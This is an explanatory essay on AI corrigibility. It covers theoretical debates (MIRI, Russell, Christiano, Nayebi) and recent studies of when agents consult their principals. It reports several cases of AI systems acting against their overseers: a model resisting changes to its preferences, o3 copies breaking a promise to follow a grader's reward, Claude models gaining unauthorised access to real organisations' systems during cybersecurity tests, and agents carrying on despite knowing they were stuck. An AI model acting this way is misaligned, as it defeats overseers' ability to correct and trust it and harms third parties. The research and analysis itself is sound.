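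This argument gives more reason to worry that the assistant will resist correction than that it will stop consulting the director. Suppose one of its goals is for her to make the decisions she wants to make. By MIRI's reasoning, the assistant will protect this goal like any other, so it should keep asking her as it becomes more capable. But if it is wrong about which decisions she wants to make, it will protect that mistaken idea too, and may resist when she tries to correct it.

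Christiano's act-based agent would avoid the conflict because it would predict that the director disapproves of being resisted. Yudkowsky replies that developers won't get this agent by rewarding its behaviour in training. He also thinks rules about types of behaviour are harder to keep stable in a very capable mind than scores for outcomes.

### Are capable agents really like this?

Several commenters on the 2025 restatement questioned MIRI's picture of a capable agent as one that scores every outcome and chooses whatever has the highest expected score. People, companies, governments and language models don't behave this way. One commenter asked why evolution, after so long, hasn't produced animals that do. One reason is that calculation uses energy, and weighing every outcome would take an impossible amount. A defender of MIRI answered that this is still the best available theory of rational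 agents and that it has worked well in economics. Others replied that the lack of a better theory isn't a reason to trust this one about AI.

Researchers have proposed agents that don't fit the theory. Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. This could leave an agent with no reason to press its shutdown button or to protect it. Another commenter noted that such an agent also needs a rule for choosing when its preferences don't decide between its options, and that only some rules would let people shut it down.

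People also disagreed about the evidence. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and says that informed people had predicted such behaviour long before. A commenter pointed to later work that found equally capable models that didn't behave this way, and accused MIRI of counting resistance as support while dismissing cooperation on the grounds that present models are too unintelligent to matter. Someone else replied that models now often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. That reply weakens the evidence on both sides, since a model that resists in an obvious test may also behave differently elsewhere.

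One commenter expected corrigibility to get harder, but slowly. In their rough calculation, each doubling in the length of the tasks an AI can do doubles the effort needed to train it to be corrigible and multiplies the total training effort by 1.5. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of the effort would be (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18, times as large. That is manageable if the share is 0.1% now, but a share of 3% would grow to more than half. The commenter later admitted being unsure how small the present share is, and expected the commercial reasons for corrigibility to weaken once people no longer understood what their AI systems were doing.

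### Asking only in order to learn

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, proposes a different answer to the problem of self-protecting goals. He would give an AI the goal of satisfying a person's preferences without telling it what they are. As in the off-switch game, its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and to let the person switch it off. MIRI's objection, called *fully updated deference*, is that both reasons disappear once the AI has learned all it expects to learn. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and includes a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky.

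Suppose the assistant thinks the director wants either the cheapest food or the shortest queues, and that each is equally likely. It scores 10 for pursuing the right aim and 0 for the wrong one. If she switches it off, she will run the food bank herself, and it expects her to achieve 8 by either standard. One day she tries to switch it off. It has three options:

- If it keeps going and guesses her aim, it expects 5.
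- If it lets her switch it off, it expects 8.
- If it stops her, finds out her aim at a cost of 1, and then pursues it, it expects 9.

When the assistant is uncertain about what the director wants, it prefers being switched off to guessing, but it would rather learn more first than do either. Once it has established that she prefers cheap food to short queues, nothing she says will change its mind, even though she really wants fresh food, which it never considered.

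An assistant that asks only when an answer is worth more than the trouble of asking will likewise ask less as it learns. In the baker example, it should ask when it thinks the chance of an objection is 2%. Once experience has lowered that estimate to 0.5%, asking would take 3 units of trouble to prevent an expected loss of only 1, so it switches bakers without consulting the director. If its estimate is right, she loses very little, but an assistant that has misunderstood her will stop asking with the same confidence.

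Russell replied that the AI in MIRI's example is certain of something false. An AI that gave some probability to people's true preferences would remain cautious, and would let people switch it off unless it already knew what they would decide. Even if its final idea of their preferences was slightly wrong, and they got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, even if it isn't certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance.

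Russell also thought MIRI undervalued the progress in having an AI look for human preferences. He compared this to square roots, where writing down a method for finding them is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he expects any rule people can currently state to end up far from what they value. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that wouldn't accept correction, though that AI would never need it.

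Much of this depends on whether the AI can end up with a mistaken belief that no evidence will change. Carey's work on robots with errors in their set of possible goals suggests that it can. Russell's figure of 99.9% also rests on the assumption that a small error in the AI's idea of people's preferences does little harm. An assistant that is right about nearly everything the director values, but doesn't know about her promise never to borrow, could do her serious damage by taking out one loan.

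Fully updated deference is a problem for an assistant that asks *only* in order to learn. The director wanted to refuse the refrigerator company herself, and the assistant's correct prediction of her refusal didn't change that. If the assistant also tries to satisfy her wish to decide, learning more about her will make it more confident that it should ask. This is the advantage of Christiano's approach, as long as the assistant doesn't conclude that she would eventually be glad to give up such decisions.

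### Parents and children

Rohin Shah thinks agents like Russell's count against the idea that corrigibility is anti-natural. These agents can plan well, and for a while they also accept corrections, learn about people's preferences and hand over resources when asked. He compares them to a parent who is much more capable than a small child, but who stops doing something that accidentally hurts the child once the child cries.

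His opponent replied that the parent has learned a fact without changing a goal. Parents also overrule their children when they think they know better, and a very capable AI would have more reason to think so. Corrigibility is most valuable when an AI's goal has gone wrong, but an AI that was no longer trying to satisfy people's preferences wouldn't want to be corrected.

Shah answered that what matters is whether people have information the AI lacks, not which is more intelligent. This is a good reason to expect that asking people questions will remain useful. However capable the food bank's assistant becomes, it can't know what a trustee told the director at dinner unless someone tells it. But Shah is mainly interested in AI of roughly human ability or somewhat above, and he finds it plausible that accepting shutdown is especially anti-natural.

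*Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the only anti-natural part of corrigibility is not resisting when people shut the agent down or change its goals. The post calls something anti-natural if a ranking of final outcomes can't easily express it. Most other things people want from a corrigible AI can go directly into its goals. For example, it would be as terrible for a shutdownable AI to build a second AI that nobody can shut down as to steer an asteroid into the Earth. The post proposes preventing both by making the AI prefer small, reversible effects.

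An assistant that cares about consulting has to care about how things happened as well as how they ended up, since a signed contract looks the same whether or not the assistant asked first. A commenter raised the same issue about manipulation, asking how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Decision theory allows preferences about how things happen, and people commonly have them.

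Another commenter suggested giving the AI the goal of doing whatever its principal currently wants, so that it would accept any change of mind. The post's author thought the AI would still have a reason to influence what the principal wanted. Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible might seek trillions of easy ones every second. The commenter replied that people would tell the AI not to manipulate them, and could refine their instructions while it was still weak enough to correct.

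### Putting deference above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes an agent that values deference more than success. His paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that a single reward added up over time can't always make an agent corrigible. The proof covers settings where shutting down earns nothing, the agent can tamper with its own reward, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. Nayebi's agent instead has five separate scores:

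total = α₁ deference + α₂ switch access + α₃ truthfulness + α₄ low impact + α₅ task

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, steeply enough that success at the task can never outweigh a failure of deference. In the simplest version, the agent can wait for approval, disable the off switch and act, or turn itself off. It scores 1 for deference if it waits and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and the weights are 70 for deference, 50 for switch access, 40 for truthfulness, 30 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting scores 140 more on deference than acting without approval. Acting could gain at most 80 on truthfulness, 30 on low impact and 20 on the task, and nothing on switch access. These gains add up to 130, so the agent waits, whatever the task is.

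Nayebi proves that the best policy for this agent is to wait for approval *whenever it can*. The agent would ask the food bank's director about a box of pens as readily as about a three-year contract. It defers reliably without knowing which decisions matter to her, but she has to answer a thousand requests a month. If the designers let it buy pens without asking, someone still has to sort important decisions from trivial ones.

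He also shows that the guarantee weakens gradually if the agent learns its scores imperfectly. With the weights above, suppose its total score is never wrong by more than 0.05, on a scale of 320 points, and its choices fall at most 0.1 short of the best. The theorem can then guarantee only that the chance of the agent acting without approval, turning itself off, lying or having an unnecessary impact is at most 7%. But the scores have to be this accurate in every possible situation, and Yudkowsky's main doubt is whether training can achieve that.

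Another theorem covers agents that make a series of decisions and may create other agents. It requires the safety margin for each score to exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the largest total that the weights allow and γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and *M* is more than 4α₄ because deference, switch access and truthfulness all have larger weights. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that cares so little about the next step has hardly any reason to protect its goals, so the theorem doesn't cover the far-sighted agents that MIRI worries about.

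Even an agent that always defers can do harm if its principal approves the wrong things. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. To guarantee benefit, he must assume that the principal refuses whenever the evidence suggests that shutting down would be better, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The director would have to judge all thousand requests well.

### What training rewards

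Recent experiments bear on Yudkowsky's claim that training will find something that only resembles deference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to seek reward from their *grader*, the automated process that scores their work during training. A model that does what its developers want behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore created cases where the two differ.

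They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

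| What the copy had learned about its grader | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a similar pattern when models could avoid a penalty by falsifying a regulatory report. In its test on a harmless matter of programming style, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed much less. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

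These results support Yudkowsky's doubts about learning from examples. The developers rewarded good work, and the models became more sensitive to the reward itself. But the study doesn't show that capable models stop deferring. The later version followed its grader's wishes more closely than the earlier one did, and it kept its promise more often when it believed that the grader valued honesty. The problem was that it had learned to defer to the grader instead of the right party. Christiano wanted an agent that predicts what its overseer would approve of after careful thought, but these models were predicting what a scoring process would reward. Højmark and colleagues also didn't test whether the models would resist having their goals changed.

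Other work suggests why training might favour this habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that training reinforces a goal more often if the goal applies in every situation. "Do what the grader rewards" is such a goal. So is "do what the principal wants", but it gets less reward whenever the grader makes a mistake. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help show whether better rewards would make deference more common instead.

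*Fitness-Seekers* also gives some reason for hope. An AI that pleases its grader only to serve a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning about when to stop pleasing it, and may lose that reasoning if it never uses it in training. An assistant that simply wants approval would have less reason to plan a betrayal, though it might still hide its mistakes.

Researchers could use the same method to study when an assistant consults its principal. They could teach one copy of the food bank's assistant that its grader rewards finished orders while the director prefers to be asked, teach another copy the reverse, and count how often each writes to her.

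## How well do current AI systems judge when to ask?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers began counting the questions that language-model agents ask and the ones they should have asked. Some agents don't notice that there is anything to ask about, while others notice but continue without asking. The difference matters because teaching an agent more about its principal helps only if the agent acts on what it knows.

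### Details that somebody left out

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or obscured three to five details in each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining how short a quick stop is. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about those details. An agent had to resolve all the removed or obscured details in a task to succeed.

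These are the results for the database tasks, where "solved" means that the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Solved with every detail supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
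| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

All four models failed to ask many necessary questions and asked many needless ones. On the programming tasks, none of them asked about more than 37% of the missing details or solved more than 10% of the tasks. Success rates are this low partly because overlooking one missing detail is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of noticing each of four missing details will notice all four only 13% of the time.

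Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not look at the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

These figures don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve without asking. The missing details also had single correct answers, and few concerned anyone's values. But the results bear on Christiano's reply to Dai, in which he treated noticing ambiguity as part of general competence. These models were competent enough to solve most of the tasks, but they still overlooked many of the missing details.

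Knowing when to ask seems to be teachable. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, on 120 tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more problems. Training on databases alone also improved its questions about programming, and training on programming alone improved its questions about databases. This gives some support to the view that knowing when to ask is a general skill that a model can learn from fairly few examples, at least where the answer is a fact about the task.

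Models differ a lot in how readily they ask, and their ranking varies between tests. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gave three models 100 sessions each of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. An assistant that waits that long may already have done something it should have asked about, such as telling the supplier that the charity is interested.

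An agent can also fail to notice what it doesn't know about a person. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to distinguish choices settled by a user's stated preferences from choices those preferences leave open. An agent with this fault may do something the user never authorised and present it as what the user wanted.

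### Permission for an action

An agent may have every fact it needs and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studies this using 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a preview image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but deleting it permanently is riskier. Ten models judged each proposed action five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

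Three computer-science students judged the same scenarios. Each student agreed with the other two in 74% to 80% of cases. The models agreed with the students' majority in 51% to 73% of cases, while a model that always asked for permission would have agreed in 48%. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most students would have acted.

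However, agreement with people can be misleading. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, although Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. The benchmark contains 48 pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. The crude rule changed its decision in only nine of these pairs (19%), while the models changed theirs in the expected direction in 46% to 71%.

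Whether the user had requested the action had the largest effect on the models' willingness to act. When the user had asked for something narrower, every model's willingness fell by at least 78 percentage points, though most of the students would still have acted in eight of the twelve such cases. Making an action irreversible reduced the models' willingness by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. If the director had asked for free refrigerators, a model like this might accept a logo on the shelter door in exchange.

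The separate figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because more than half of the pairs used to test them also differed in some other way. Pochampally found clearer evidence that the models could follow a rule about when to ask much better than they could work one out. When three of the models had a written policy that settled each case, they decided correctly at least 97% of the time, and all six of their mistakes were needless questions.

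### Rules that developers write

Developers give their models some rules about when to ask. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 advises them to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. It also warns that waiting for people can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude make its choices easy to reverse and keep working in the meantime. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which can cover which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop for approval.

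A model can often recognise a destructive action without knowing much about the user, though not always, as Armstrong's bucket of bathwater shows. Another rule in Claude's constitution requires more knowledge of its principals. Claude should not take high-stakes actions on its own that they have prohibited or *would* prohibit if asked, so it has to predict what they would say, as Christiano's act-based agent does.

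Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system that combines both kinds of rule. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user.

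These signs need a lot of context to interpret. Uploading code may be routine or may leak a company's secrets, so the check also considers whether the destination is public, private or trusted. It also compares actions with the user's intentions. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check detected that Claude had instead chosen a role with full administrative control. For the food bank, a comparable system might use general signs, such as the cost and length of a commitment, along with the director's two sentences about borrowing and her board.

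### What one person wants to be asked

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents can learn from experience how users want to be helped. They created four simulated users from characters in two television comedies and disguised their identities. Each user worked with an agent in 99 sessions over four months. The users had 14 kinds of preference, such as how much the agent should do on its own and how it should request information. They never stated these preferences outright, but they reacted when the agent got them wrong.

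At the end, the agents had to choose the right way to treat each user in new situations. Choosing at random would have been right 45% of the time. Agents with no memory of the sessions scored 50%, as did agents with any of three systems that search past conversations. The best memory system, a running file of notes that the agent read in full, raised the score to 59%. When the researchers told the agents directly what the user preferred, the agents chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

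Much of the difficulty was in retrieving the right memory. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder from an agent, and all four memory systems had stored the objection. When a similar decision came up, the three search-based systems failed to find it, and the agent again chose to contact the user unprompted. The fourth system, a file of notes, avoided this mistake but often applied the user's work preferences to their personal life, or the reverse. Better memory systems might fix both problems, so these low scores don't show that such preferences are inherently hard to learn.

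Li and colleagues contrast their results with a separate benchmark, on which agents using some of the same memory systems answered most questions about users' tastes and choices correctly. This is only weak evidence that knowing how a person wants to be involved is harder than knowing what they like, because the two benchmarks use different questions.

A proper test would have the same models predict, for the same people, both what each person would choose and when that person would want to be asked. No published study appears to have done this.

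The closest study is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 205 people whether an AI assistant could share particular pieces of personal data, such as a passport number for a flight booking. Participants could answer "yes, always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "no, never". On average, they chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11%, so in more than half of cases they wanted the assistant to ask again.

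Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these decisions from a person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people. It was right 85% of the time, compared with about 69% for a system that always predicted "yes". It was right 67% of the time with no earlier answers from the person, and 78% with answers about one to four requests. But the researchers trained and tested it only on the "always" and "never" answers, which people gave when they were willing to delegate the decision. They left out the cases in which people wanted the assistant to check with them.

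The system could also decline to predict when it was unsure. Its most confident predictions were right 94% of the time but covered only 26% of the requests. An assistant could use this confidence to decide when to ask, but it would ask only to learn, and would still refuse the refrigerators on the director's behalf.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that predicts when its user is likely to step in and asks only at those moments. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an existing agent that lets people intervene at any step. This suggests that an agent can predict when people want to be involved well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether this is easier than predicting what they would choose.

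Wu and colleagues' data might allow a direct comparison, because each of the four answer options combines a decision with a preference about being asked. Researchers could train one model to predict "yes" or "no" and another to predict "ask me" or "don't ask me", then compare how many earlier answers each needs. The test would be narrow, since choosing whether to share a passport number is much simpler than ranking outcomes.

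### Knowing and carrying on

An agent that has noticed a problem may still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote while working. In 45% of the failures they classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, even though it could have asked for help.

Pochampally found a similar gap between what models judge and what they do. After the models had judged the proposed actions, Pochampally gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for questioning the user. Every model asked less often than its judgments suggested. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but it stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The tasks didn't show the model a proposed action or mention permission, so it may not have thought about permission,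 or it may have thought about it and proceeded anyway. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, testing only a model's judgments is likely to overstate how often it will consult anyone.

More serious failures happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models to break into a fictional target and said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it. No person took part once a run had started, so a model that doubted its authority should have stopped.

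In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. When the researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but it discounted them while pursuing its task. An assistant that has exchanged forty friendly messages with a supplier might likewise treat a three-year commitment as a formality, although it would flag the same clause if shown it alone.

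Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. The researchers replayed the moment when it committed to a harmful plan, and added signs that it was dealing with the real internet. The model mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued with actions outside its test environment about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message said unambiguously that the system was live and on the public internet.

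Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it questioned its authority in only 1.5% of replays. It accessed the company's system in 69% of unmodified replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer message from the operator reduced it to zero.

A reminder also became less effective within a few turns. When the researchers told Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. An instruction that an assistant always follows in a short test may therefore have less effect partway through a long job.

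Anthropic can't be sure what the models believed. In July it largely accepted their written statements that they were in a simulation, but it later decided it had relied on those statements too much. It looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But the incidents show that a capable model can have good evidence that it should stop, and sometimes acknowledge that evidence, and still continue.

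### When people stop reading the questions

Agents ask questions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%).

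These figures suggest that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but they don't show that it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may prompt others. Almost all the data come from programming, and Claude itself classified the sessions and the reasons.

Newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%). Experienced users seem to prefer watching the agent and stepping in when needed, rather than approving each action.

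In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks while approving or rejecting Claude's commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

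The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also favours the automated check because it counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the fall from 17% to 5% doesn't depend on that comparison. An assistant that asks about everything uses up the attention its principal needs for the important questions. This is a problem for Nayebi's simplest agent, which waits for approval whenever it can.

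Fewer questions can leave people feeling more in control. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) found that users of an agent that handed decisions back only in risky situations reported more control than users of an agent with no autonomy.

The kind of question matters as well. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's economic researchers found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. The food bank's director would probably read a one-page plan for the month's purchases more carefully than her fiftieth request to approve an order, as long as the plan mentioned the logo.
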